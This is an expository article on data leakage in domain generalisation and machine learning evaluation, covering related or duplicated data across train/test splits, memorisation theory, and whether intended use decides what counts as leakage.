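# Leakage in domain generalisation tests when related data appear in both training and test sets

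## Domain generalisation and the ways related data cross a split

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine learning model on data from several sources so that it works on data from a new source. Each source is called a domain, and may be a hospital, a camera, a style of drawing or a single person. Models often fail at this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions systems trained on one hospital's data that did badly at other hospitals, and self-driving systems that perform poorly in unfamiliar light and weather.

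To test domain generalisation, researchers keep one domain out of training and score the model on it. The score measures how well the model generalises to new domains only if the held-out domain is new to the model. If that domain contains copies of the training data or closely related data, the model can score well by recognising examples similar to those it was trained on.

### Holding out one person at a time

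*Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024), a survey of leakage, uses the example of predicting a person's emotion from fMRI, a brain scan that tracks blood flow. Suppose twenty people each contribute a few hundred scans, each labelled with an emotion such as "fear" or "joy". The researcher trains the model on some of the scans (the training set) and scores it on the rest (the test set). If the researcher splits the scans at random, every person will have scans in both sets. A good score then shows that the model works for people whose scans it was trained on, which is of little use to a clinic that needs predictions for new patients.

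In a leave-one-domain-out test on data from twenty people, the researcher treats each person as a domain. They train the model on nineteen people, test it on the twentieth, and repeat this until each person has been held out once. The result is the average over the twenty rounds.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal formally. There are M training domains, and the examples in domain j come from a distribution P_j(X, Y) over inputs X (the scans) and labels Y (the emotions). The task is to find the function f with the smallest expected loss, E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is and the pair (x, y) comes from an unseen test domain. Training may not use any data from that domain, even without labels. Using unlabelled data from the test domain makes the problem domain adaptation instead.

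This definition requires the test domain to differ from the M training domains. It does not rule out a test domain that is related to them, so leakage is still possible.

### The twin in the training set

Suppose two of the twenty people are twin sisters. When one sister is the test subject, the researcher keeps all her scans out of the training set, but her twin's scans are still in it. Apicella and colleagues point out that brain structure and function are heritable, so the model may rely on the twins' similarity instead of learning how brain and emotion are related in people generally.

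A flexible model trained on nineteen brains can learn that certain activity goes with fear in most people. It can also learn that some idiosyncratic pattern goes with fear in brains laid out like one particular brain in the training set. This second rule is useless for a stranger, but it may work nearly as well for a twin as for the person it was learned from. Such a rule is a familiarity-based shortcut, which works by recognising a known source or example and fails on unrelated data.

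This fault is usually called leakage. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) compares the development of a model to a closed physical system, and defines leakage as an inflow of information that belongs only to the later stage of use. A slightly more general definition, which also covers the twins, is that leakage is information that reaches training even though the model should not have it under the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model works on people it has never seen, and one of the test subjects is a woman whose twin is in the training set, data from her twin sister's brain is arguably such information.

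Leave-one-domain-out treats the twenty people as independent draws from one population, an assumption that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state explicitly when they discuss the same procedure as a way of choosing a model's settings. A pair of twins among the twenty violates this assumption. In two of the twenty rounds, the held-out person has a twin in the training set, but hardly any future patients will. If everyone contributed equally many scans, the leakage rate (the share of test examples with at least one related example in training) is 10%.

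Suppose the model scores 90% in those two rounds and 70% in the other eighteen, for an average of 72%. The inflation is the measured score minus the score the same method gets when related data don't cross the split. If the model would also have scored 70% on each twin without the other in the training set, the inflation is two points. These figures are invented, but they show that an average can obscure two badly inflated scores. Apicella and colleagues present the twins as a hypothetical scenario, without an experiment, and in the measurements they cite, family ties had little or no effect on most predictions.

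### Shared data and shared sources

Apicella and colleagues sort leakage by the stage at which it enters: data collection or assembly, preprocessing, or splitting. They distinguish similarity leakage from distribution leakage at the splitting stage.

Similarity leakage means that the training and test sets share data. They may share whole examples, as when careless sampling puts the same scan in both sets, or they may share parts of examples. The second kind happens easily with EEG, the recording of electrical activity at the scalp. Researchers cut a long recording into short windows, often with each window overlapping half of the previous one, and a random split then puts neighbouring windows in different sets.

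Distribution leakage can occur even when the training and test sets share no data. It arises when examples come from several sources with different distributions and the split ignores these differences, although the task requires it to account for them. The model can then exploit quirks of a source that appears in both sets, such as the noise of one scanner or patterns particular to one person's brain. Apicella and colleagues illustrate this with artificial sources that they moved progressively further apart. Accuracy stayed high at every distance with a random split, but fell as the distance grew when whole sources were held out. The random split had therefore hidden how poorly the model handled unfamiliar sources.

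They classify the twins as distribution leakage, which is a slightly awkward fit because their remedy is to split by source, and the researcher in the example has already done that. The split failed because the list of sources counts the twins as two separate people, though they are not fully independent. The same paper also mentions family ties when it discusses data collection, so the categories are not sharply separated. The distinction is still useful, because a search for repeated scans would catch similarity leakage but would never find the twins.

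### How related data get across

Related examples share an origin or closely resemble each other. They range from exact copies and near-duplicates (copies with slight changes, such as cropping or re-encoding) to recordings of twins.

Most copies come from merged datasets. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020), a review of models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest images, describes "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. If researchers mistake a Frankenstein dataset and one of its source datasets for two separate domains, and train on one and test on the other, the same images appear in both the training and test sets.

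Apicella and colleagues simulated this process with a series of datasets for an artificial two-class problem. Each dataset after the first mixed new examples with copies from earlier ones. At each stage they trained a small neural network and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, which uses a different fifth of the data as the test set in each of five rounds. They did this with the copies in place and again after removing from each test fold any examples that also appeared in the training folds. Over ten repetitions, the copies inflated accuracy by a growing amount as the series went on. The simulation shows how the problem builds up, but because it used exact copies and random folds, it gives little idea of how much accuracy would be inflated when someone holds out a whole real dataset.

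Real collections do have this structure, though. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,034 public datasets containing about 565,000 three-dimensional medical images and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs. They counted the 782 datasets from one repository, OpenNeuro, as a single dataset, which left 253. Of these, 136 overlapped with others, and 107 were linked in one cluster.

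Part of the reason is that several collections can reuse the same dataset. FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both include AutoPET, so a model trained on one collection and tested on the other is tested partly on data it has already seen. Data can also be reused in several steps. The liver scans in LiTS went into both AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, and both of those later went into AbdomenAtlas 1.1. LiTS also overlaps with MSD03, despite the different name. A researcher who checks only dataset names and direct sources will miss most of this overlap.

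Sometimes most of the test set also appears in the training data. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, compared public collections of brain-tumour MRI and found that 82.9% of the SARTAJ collection is also in the Nickparvar collection. Nickparvar's documentation lists SARTAJ as a source, yet papers have continued to treat the two as separate datasets. When a study trains on Nickparvar and presents SARTAJ as external validation, about four in five of the test images were also in the training data.

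*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) checks for near-duplicates in the data for a colonoscopy model trained on one dataset and tested on four from other centres. None of the four contained a near-duplicate of a training image, but 55 of the 60 images in one of them, CVC-300, also appear in another, CVC-ColonDB. Because both are test sets, the overlap only means that some images are counted twice. In a leave-one-domain-out test over the same datasets, it would invalidate the result for CVC-300, since nearly all of its images would be in the training set when CVC-300 was held out.

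A source can also appear on both sides of a split through repeated recordings that aren't copies of one another. Apicella and colleagues describe a study of Alzheimer's disease that used about 1,200 MRI scans from 340 patients. The researchers first split the scans at random, so the same patient could appear in both training and test sets. When they repeated the experiment with each patient in only one set, accuracy fell by about 8%. That drop counts as inflated accuracy if the claim is about new patients, as it normally would be. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images in the Nickparvar collection to a patient, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

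Holding out whole people prevents this leakage when each person is a domain. When the domain is a hospital or a recording session, the same person can appear in two domains. Apicella and colleagues describe a subject completing several EEG sessions in one day, with each session treated as a domain. Traces of eye blinks and muscle movements may persist from one session to the next, and a model can use them to make predictions without learning anything about the subject's state of mind.

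Kinship is one way that distinct examples can share an origin. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found another in Rotated MNIST, a benchmark in which each domain shows handwritten digits at a different angle. In the usual version, every domain contains the same 1,000 digits, so a model tested on a digit at 75 degrees has already trained on that digit at 60. The angle is new, as intended, but the handwriting is the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as a leak of test data, so they divided the digits among the domains instead.

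Related data may also have entered before the experiment began, through the data used to pretrain the model. Yu and colleagues warn that several test domains resemble ImageNet, the photo collection on which most models in this field are first trained. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger (2026) found semantic duplicates of 76% of one programming test in the training data of the language model Olmo 3.

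### Tuning and preprocessing on the held-out domain

Even without related data, a researcher can spoil the test by training the model with many different settings and keeping whichever does best on the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensors, repeats the warning. Yu and colleagues put the gain in accuracy at 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points on two large image benchmarks.

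Computing preprocessing statistics on the held-out domain is a separate mistake, made for instance by standardising all the scans with a mean and standard deviation calculated partly from the held-out person's scans. Apicella and colleagues shifted artificial test data away from the training data and found that standardising in this way kept accuracy deceptively stable, because the statistics already included the shifted data.

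Both are procedural errors that a researcher can avoid by not using the held-out domain until the final evaluation, but this does not prevent leakage through the twin.

### Three views of the problem

Researchers disagree about whether related data, such as data from a pair of twins, may be divided between the training and test sets. The strictest view is that they never may, whatever the model is for. Others think it depends on the intended use, and count a relative in the training set as leakage only if the people the model will serve would have no relatives there. A third view, based on measurements, is that related data often change scores little, so a result can be roughly right even when some related data cross the split.

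## The view that no related data may cross the split

The strictest rule keeps each group of related examples entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, whatever the model is for. The argument for this rule is based on how flexible models learn.

### How a model recognises a relative

One twin sister, Ada, is in the training set, and the other, Bea, is held out. Training adjusts the model until it gives the right emotion for nearly all of Ada's scans. If a pattern common to most people gives the wrong answer for one of these scans, the model can still fit that scan by associating its label with something specific to Ada's brain, such as the shape of a particular fold and the activity around it. Bea's brain has a similar fold. If one of her scans also shows similar activity, the model's internal values are close to those for Ada's scan, so it gives the same label. That label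 is correct if Bea was in the same emotional state.

This raises the score only if the relatives share the features the model stored and share the label more often than they would by chance. If the sisters' brains looked alike but their labels were unrelated, Ada's stored label would be right for Bea about as often as a guess.

How easily relatives meet these conditions depends on the task. In the Alzheimer's study from the previous section, a patient's scans will mostly have the same diagnosis, so just recognising the patient helps the model a lot. In the emotion task, everyone contributes scans under every label, so recognising Bea as "someone like Ada" helps only if the model has learned Ada's own mapping from activity to emotion and Bea's mapping resembles it.

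Apicella and colleagues describe two EEG experiments that show how much the shared label matters. In the first, researchers showed people pictures of objects, one class at a time, and trained a model to tell from the EEG which class a person was looking at. Every test trial came from a block that had also supplied many training examples, and all the trials in a block shared timing artefacts and the same label. Another group later repeated the experiment with new recordings and could not reproduce the original high accuracy when they showed the pictures in random order. Trials recorded close together could still resemble each other, but the resemblance no longer indicated the label.

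Related examples may also only tend to share a label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model could make reasonably good predictions from the hospital alone, without learning much about the disease.

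### Why accurate models memorise

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect that even a well-trained model will learn Ada's peculiarities. He starts by observing that deep networks typically fit 95–100% of their training labels even when their test accuracy is only 50–80%. They can even fit over 90% of the labels in ImageNet when those labels have been replaced with random ones, which leaves no general pattern to learn.

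Feldman defines memorisation by comparing two training runs. Let A be the training procedure, S the training set, and (x_i, y_i) one example in it. The degree to which A memorises that example's label is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S predicts y_i for x_i] − Pr[model trained on S without example i predicts y_i for x_i].

A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only because the example was in its training data. A value near 0 usually means the model could have predicted the label correctly from the other examples.

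His explanation is that real data have a long tail. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations (a species, seen from some angle, in some setting), a few common and many rare. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising its one example should improve predictions on the rest of it, which lowers the overall error by an amount on the order of 1/n. If the example is an outlier that will practically never recur, memorising it gains nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorise the example in either case.

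Feldman turns this into a lower bound on error. In a simplified setting with correct labels,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen training examples that the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the average frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once in the n draws. He works this out for 50,000 samples from 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i). About 17% of the samples appear only once, and each one that the learner fails to fit costs at least 0.47/n in expected error. A learner that doesn't fit them ends up about seven percentage points worse than the best possible, in a case where the best possible error is about 15%.

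Exactly the same brain scan never appears twice, so in practice memorising a label matters only if it affects predictions on similar examples. Feldman therefore assumes what he calls coupling, which means that the model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation correlates with its prediction on a random other member. He also assumes that all members of a subpopulation have the same label. Together these are the two conditions for recognising a relative. He shows that coupling holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions if the subpopulations are distinct enough. For deep networks he argues only that it is likely, since they behave partly like nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example.

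Feldman defends memorisation, and the benefit he describes is real when future data come from the same mixture as the training data. Supporters of the strict view accept his mechanism but point out that the benefit doesn't extend to patients unrelated to anyone in the training set. Ada represents Bea's subpopulation in the training set, so the model can reuse Ada's label for Bea. A new patient from a family that nobody has scanned may belong to a subpopulation with no representative, in which case the model has no stored label to reuse.

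Under Feldman's theory, training models to memorise less is also an unattractive solution. A drastic way to do so is differentially private training, which formally limits how much any one example can affect the model. In one comparison he cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on the photographed house numbers of SVHN. A researcher who wants both an accurate model and a test without leakage therefore has to deal with related data when splitting the dataset.

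The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text have supported the theory, but that it is unclear how well its theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If so, some of what a model memorises from Ada could also be useful for strangers, and it would be wrong to equate memorisation with recognition.

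### One training image and its near-copy

The theory implies that a single training example can decide a model's answer on a similar test example. To look for such pairs, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the influence of each training example on each test example. Influence is defined like memorisation, except that the model predicts on the test example instead of the training example.

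Retraining a network without each of 50,000 examples in turn, enough times to average out the randomness of training, would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training set, so about 70% of the networks were trained on any given image. They estimated that image's influence on a test image by comparing the test image's accuracy between networks trained with and without the training image.

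They selected pairs in which both images had the same label, the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15. This gave 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet, but only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, or 8.88% of the test set, and 774 of these depended strongly on just one training image.

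An influence above 0.4 means that adding one training image raises the chance of a correct answer on a given test image by more than 40 percentage points. Pairs with influence this high were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retrained the network, repeating this 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 test images they had influenced fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from those 888 images, so the removed images had mainly helped the network classify similar test images.

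The drop of almost 27 points is unlikely to be the typical effect of a relative, because Feldman and Zhang chose pairs with a large influence and required the labels to match. More than 80% of the influences they found were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different series, which many researchers would not count as leakage. They also used each benchmark's ordinary training and test sets, without holding out a domain. The experiment does establish that the mechanism exists in standard networks. The mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to one design, since four architectures gave similar sets of memorised examples and influential pairs.

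Another of their experiments suggests that relatives have to stay out of every stage of training. To save time, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random 70% subsets. Only 38 examples then had memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The other layers had already been trained on the examples withheld from the last layer. Similarly, if a researcher removes Ada's scans only when fitting the final layer, the rest of the network has still been trained on them.

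For text, *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measures influence across 1,000 language models trained on question-and-answer records, some of which have artificial near-duplicates that differ by one token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. It uses these near-duplicates because earlier research found that they add substantially to memorisation.

### Why the held-out domain has to be unrelated

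Geirhos and colleagues distinguish rules that work only on a model's training data, rules that also work on new data from the same distribution, and rules that keep working when the distribution changes. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on new data from the same distribution but fails on different data. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons by the shape's position, because the training stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Nobody can detect this with test images that have the same layout, but the network performs at chance when the shapes are moved to new positions.

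A held-out domain, like the moved shapes, is meant to expose a shortcut. The rule "brains like Ada's, with this activity, mean fear" should fail on a new person and lower the score. But the rule still works when the new person is Bea. The researcher has nominally changed the domain, but for this rule the test is nearly a same-distribution test. Geirhos and colleagues consider such tests unable to distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

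### What relatives do to the score

The effect on the score follows from simple counting. Suppose there are T test examples, and a share p of them have a relative in training, so that p is the leakage rate. Let a_u be the accuracy on unrelated examples and a_r the accuracy on those with a relative. The model gets (1 − p)T × a_u of the unrelated examples right and pT × a_r of the related ones. Adding these and dividing by T gives

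measured accuracy = (1 − p) × a_u + p × a_r.

Let b be the accuracy on the same related examples after their relatives are removed from the training set. If accuracy on the unrelated examples stays the same, the inflation is p × (a_r − b). One can often assume that people with twins are as easy to classify as anyone else, in which case b equals a_u.

The CIFAR-100 experiment allows a rough check of this arithmetic. With p at 0.0888 and a fall of 26.76 points in accuracy on affected images, the expected fall across the whole test set is 0.0888 × 26.76, or 2.38 points. The actual fall was 2.54 points, because accuracy also dropped slightly on the other test images. Apicella and colleagues varied p directly by copying between 0% and 100% of an artificial test set into the training data, and found that copying even a small share inflated accuracy.

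Now take an invented study of twenty people that recruited heavily among twins: eight pairs and four people without a relative in the study. Everyone contributes the same number of scans. The model is right 60% of the time on people without a relative in training and 90% of the time on people with one. In a leave-one-person-out test, sixteen of the twenty have their twin in the training set, so p = 16/20 = 0.8 and the score is

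0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.84.

If the researcher holds out whole families instead, nobody has a relative in training and the score is 0.60. The inflation is 24 points.

Leave-one-person-out always leaves the test subject's twin in training, because it trains on everyone else. Holding out a larger random group sometimes puts both twins in the test set. If a researcher holds out k of n people at random, a test subject's twin is in training with probability (n − k)/(n − 1). The table applies this formula to the same twenty people, assuming for simplicity that accuracy doesn't otherwise depend on how many people are in the training set.

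| Held out in each round | Chance that a test subject's twin is in training | Leakage rate p | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 100% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 4 people at random | 84% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 people at random | 53% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Whole families | 0% | 0 | 0.60 |

Researchers like to hold out one person at a time because it leaves the most data for training. When the data contain twins, this is the worst of these options, because each held-out twin's sibling stays in the training set. Averaging over all twenty rounds doesn't cancel the error, because it is in the same direction in every round that holds out a twin.

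A claim about unseen people is a claim about a_u, and the score of 0.84 constrains a_u very little. Since a_r can't exceed 1, the formula gives a_u ≥ (score − p)/(1 − p), which here is (0.84 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.2. A model that was always right on unrelated people and right 80% of the time on twins would also score 0.84, so accuracy on unrelated people could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The bound is much tighter with one pair of twins among twenty people, as in the previous section, where the score of 72% implies an accuracy of at least 69% on unrelated people. The case for the strict view is strongest when the leakage rate is high or unknown.

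### How relatives can change which method wins

Leakage can inflate scores most for the methods that memorise most, so there is no reason to expect it to raise all scores equally. Unequal inflation is a bigger problem for comparing methods than equal inflation would be.

Suppose a second method is right 70% of the time on strangers and 75% of the time on people with a twin in training. In the study above it scores 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.74, ten points below the first method, although it is ten points better on strangers. With these accuracies, the first method scores higher whenever p is above 0.4, and a researcher who chooses by score will then choose the method that does worse on new patients.

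*Memory Dial* (2026) introduces a way to train language models with an adjustable setting for how strongly they memorise. On the Turkish part of XCOPA, a multilingual test of everyday causal reasoning, raising the setting from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 55.8% to 63.4% on items the model had seen in training, but only from 55.6% to 56.4% on unseen items. The gains on the Chinese part were almost the same. If 80% of a test set were seen items, the stronger memoriser would appear about six points better, although it is only 0.8 points better on unseen items.

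In this case memorisation helped a little on unseen items too, so leakage would exaggerate the difference between the two settings without reversing their order. The seen items were also training items themselves, a more extreme overlap than test items that are only related to training items.

### How common leakage is in published research

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) is the best-known survey of the problem. It covers 22 papers that found errors in the use of machine learning across 17 scientific fields, and leakage appeared in every one. Together, the papers identified 294 affected studies. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, partly because fields use different words for the same errors, which makes them hard to search for, and because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

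By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that the two researchers maintain, had grown to 41 papers covering 648 affected studies in 30 fields. Eleven of the papers report dependence between training and test data, and another four report duplicates. One review of satellite imaging found dependence in all 17 studies it examined, and one in molecular biology found it in 42 of 59. Much of the leakage on the list does not involve related examples, because many of the studies had no separate test set or used the test data to select their input variables.

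These figures show how often researchers make the mistake, but not how much it changed their results. To measure the effect, Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars. They found four papers in leading political science journals that reported better results from complex machine learning models than from logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better. This is a real case of leakage producing a false ranking, though the causes differed from those in the case of the twins. In three of the papers, the leakage came from how missing values were filled in, and the fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome.

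Kapoor and Narayanan classify leakage into eight types and treat duplicates and dependence separately. They class duplicates as a failure to keep training and test data apart, and dependence, which would include the twins, as a failure of the test set to represent the population the claim is about. They give two examples of dependence. A histopathology study claimed to predict mutations in new patients but used images from the same patients on both sides of the split, and models of protein function were tested on proteins from families that were also in the training data.

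Kapoor and Narayanan don't count dependence between training and test data as leakage if the population that the claim is about has the same kind of dependence. The strict view rejects this exception. The best argument for rejecting it is that researchers often don't know how their data depend on each other, a difficulty that Kapoor and Narayanan raise themselves. To use the exception properly, a researcher would have to know how often test subjects have relatives in the training set, how close those relatives are, and whether the same will be true of future patients. Separating all the relatives they can find takes only the first two kinds of information, in enough detail to form the groups. Separating more than the intended use requires usually makes the score too low, which is less of a problem for a clinic than a model that works only for relatives of people in the training set.

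## The view that the intended use decides what counts as leakage

Supporters of the strict rule accept a score that may be too low in order to be cautious. Others consider a score that is too low as much an error as one that is too high. They hold that test cases should relate to the training data in the same way as the cases the model will meet later. If some of those later cases will come from sources in the training data, a test that excludes such sources measures the wrong quantity.

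*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) applies this principle to medicine. If a model will diagnose people who are not in its training data, the researcher must keep all of a person's records on one side of the split. If it will predict the future state of a patient whose data it was trained on, the researcher should train on that patient's earlier records and test on later ones. If it will be used at another clinic, the researcher should hold out whole clinics.

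### The leakage rate in use

In the mixture formula from the previous section, accuracy depends on the leakage rate p. On the present view the right p is the one found in use, which may not be zero. Write p_test for the leakage rate in the test and p_use for the share of future cases that will have a relative in the training data. If the model is equally accurate in the test and in use on each kind of case, then

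measured accuracy − accuracy in use = (p_test − p_use) × (a_r − a_u).

In the invented study with eight pairs of twins, the model was right 60% of the time on strangers and 90% of the time on people with a twin in training. If a clinic uses the model for a follow-up programme in which half the patients have a twin in the training data, its accuracy there will be 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.75. Leave-one-person-out gave 0.84, which is nine points too high, but the stricter test, which holds out whole families, gave 0.60, which is fifteen points too low. For a clinic that sees only strangers, p_use is practically zero and the strict test gives the right figure.

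Matching p is not always enough, because some relatives are closer than others. If each person in the test set has a twin in the training set, but the clinic will mostly see cousins of people in the training set, a_r will be lower in use than in the test.

### Pens, people and sessions

Apicella and colleagues give several examples in which the same overlap is leakage for one task and harmless for another. In one, a forensic ink study, a classifier had to identify the brand or model of pen that made a stroke. The researchers compared a split that kept all strokes from each pen in either the training set or the test set with a split that allowed them in both. They considered the second acceptable because an analyst wants to know the type of pen, not which individual pen made the stroke, and because a good test set should resemble future samples.

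This reason doesn't obviously support the conclusion. The stroke on a questioned document will often come from a pen that nobody has sampled. All strokes from one pen also have the same label, so recognising the pen is enough to get the type right, just as recognising a patient was enough in the Alzheimer's study. The looser split matches the intended use if the reference collection probably contains the suspect's own pen. It is also harmless if pens of one model are so alike that a second pen adds nothing, but then the two splits should give about the same score.

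The brain recordings are a clearer case. If a model has to recognise emotions in new people, having the same person's recordings in both the training and test sets causes leakage. If it only has to work for one person whose earlier recordings are available, Apicella and colleagues see no leakage in using them. That person's idiosyncrasies then help the model, because they will still be present when it is used.

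Time matters in a similar way. In the example of several EEG sessions in one day, Apicella and colleagues would allow a model to benefit from traces that persist between sessions if it has to make predictions about nearby periods, but not if the periods are far apart. A test on sessions from the same day could be fair for a headset that its owner recalibrates every morning, but the score would be misleading for a headset calibrated once and worn for a year.

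Apicella and colleagues are less consistent about what they call transductive learning, where the model only has to label a fixed collection that the researcher already has. In their example, a person labels some excerpts from a set of documents and a model labels the rest. Excerpts from one document can be in both groups, so the model may learn to recognise documents instead of categories. They still count this as leakage if the task assumes that the excerpts are independent. But if the unlabelled excerpts do come from partly labelled documents, recognising the document helps the model label them, and it is hard to see why a test should exclude that help.

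### An audit of 128 time-series datasets

Researchers usually compare methods for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or motion-sensor readings, on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced each dataset to its origin. They asked what would count as a new case for a model in real use, and whether the test set contains such cases.

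In 41 of the 128 datasets, the test set depends on the training set. In 17 of these, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In the other 24, the two sets have no series in common but share a source, such as a person or a recording session. Another 65 datasets have too little documentation to check, and only seven clearly keep the relevant sources apart. The remaining 15 are simulated or consist of different periods of one ongoing process.

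Exact copies are hard to defend under any intended use, since a deployed model will rarely receive an input identical to a training example. In the Crop dataset, 2,753 of the 16,800 test series also appear in the training set. The classifier MiniRocket got 99.2% of these right, compared with 72.2% of the others. The difference was larger in InlineSkate, at 100% against 47.1%, but only six of the 550 test series were copies, so they can have added about one percentage point to the score at most. Copies can also lower a score. In ElectricDevices, some identical series have conflicting labels, and MiniRocket got only 36.5% of the copied series right, against 75.2% of the rest.

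According to Swelam and colleagues, whether the training and test sets may share a source, such as a person, depends on the task. In class recognition, the model has to recognise a class, such as a gesture, in people it has never seen, so nobody may appear in both sets. In instance recognition, the model has to identify a known individual again, so the same individuals must appear in both sets, but the test needs new recordings of them.

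A set of muscle recordings from five people has a leakage problem in each of two uses. One UCR dataset uses the recordings to classify hand grasps, and the same five people appear in training and test. Another uses them to identify the person, which makes the shared people legitimate, but each person was recorded in a single session, so the model may recognise how the electrodes were placed that day. Three datasets for identifying which of 52 pigs produced a blood-pressure or airway-pressure trace have the same problem, because the training and test series are earlier and later parts of the same recordings.

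The auditors' verdicts on shared sources depend on how they assume the model will be used. GesturePebbleZ1 and GesturePebbleZ2 contain gestures by the same four people. In the first, the training and test data come from different occasions, but all four people appear in both. In the second, two people are in the training set and the other two are in the test set. Swelam and colleagues fault the first and pass the second because they assume the model will be used on new wearers of the watch. For a watch that learns its owner's gestures, the first would be the better test.

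The archive often doesn't state an intended use, so the auditors had to infer one. AI agents drafted and cross-checked the records, and the researchers decided the verdicts where the agents disagreed or had low confidence. A direct comparison of the files identified the 17 datasets with copies, but some of the 24 with shared sources could pass under a different intended use.

### Splitting by record or by patient

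Saeb and colleagues were mainly concerned with medical studies that collect many records from each person. They illustrate the problem with two healthy people who walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second and two Parkinson's patients who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that diagnoses a new person from walking speed will misjudge the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so it is right about half the time. If the researcher instead splits ten records per person at random between the training and test sets, the model can be right every time by identifying the person rather than the disease, because each of the four walks at a different speed.

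To measure the effect, they used 10,299 records of smartphone data from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to identify the activity. When they split the data by record, the error was 2% with only two people and hardly changed as they added more. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and 9% with thirty. It levelled off at around 7% when they used 30 folds, so that each round trained on 29 people and tested on one.

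This alone doesn't establish which figure is right, so they also simulated patients and healthy people. Each simulated record combined an effect of the disease, a component fixed for each person, and variation between records. They then generated ten more people and measured the error on them directly. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to this error, while splitting by record greatly underestimated it. The gap narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

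They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes for people in general, and 28 (45%) had split by record. The median error was 5.6% in the papers that split by record and 13% in those that split by person. The papers studied different problems, so the choice of split may not explain the whole difference.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains comments by two reviewers of the Saeb paper and a reply by Saeb's group. Max Little, one of the reviewers, objected that records can cluster by person and still be statistically independent. In his model, each person has their own distribution, and each record is a separate draw from the mixture of these distributions. A random split then gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as the standard theory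 of cross-validation requires. A split by person gives them different distributions, because the test person's cluster is missing from the training set.

Little supported this view with speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he examined, each person's values had a detectably different distribution from everyone else's, but successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated. He concluded that a model trained without a person's data may underfit, or miss part of the pattern. The lack of that data could then partly explain the higher error when data are split by person, and the lower error when they are split by record may be accurate.

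He also argued that researchers should remove the confound instead of changing the split. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can succeed by detecting age, and splitting by person won't reveal this. He advised trying both splits and treating an unexpected gap between their results as a sign that the model may be recognising people.

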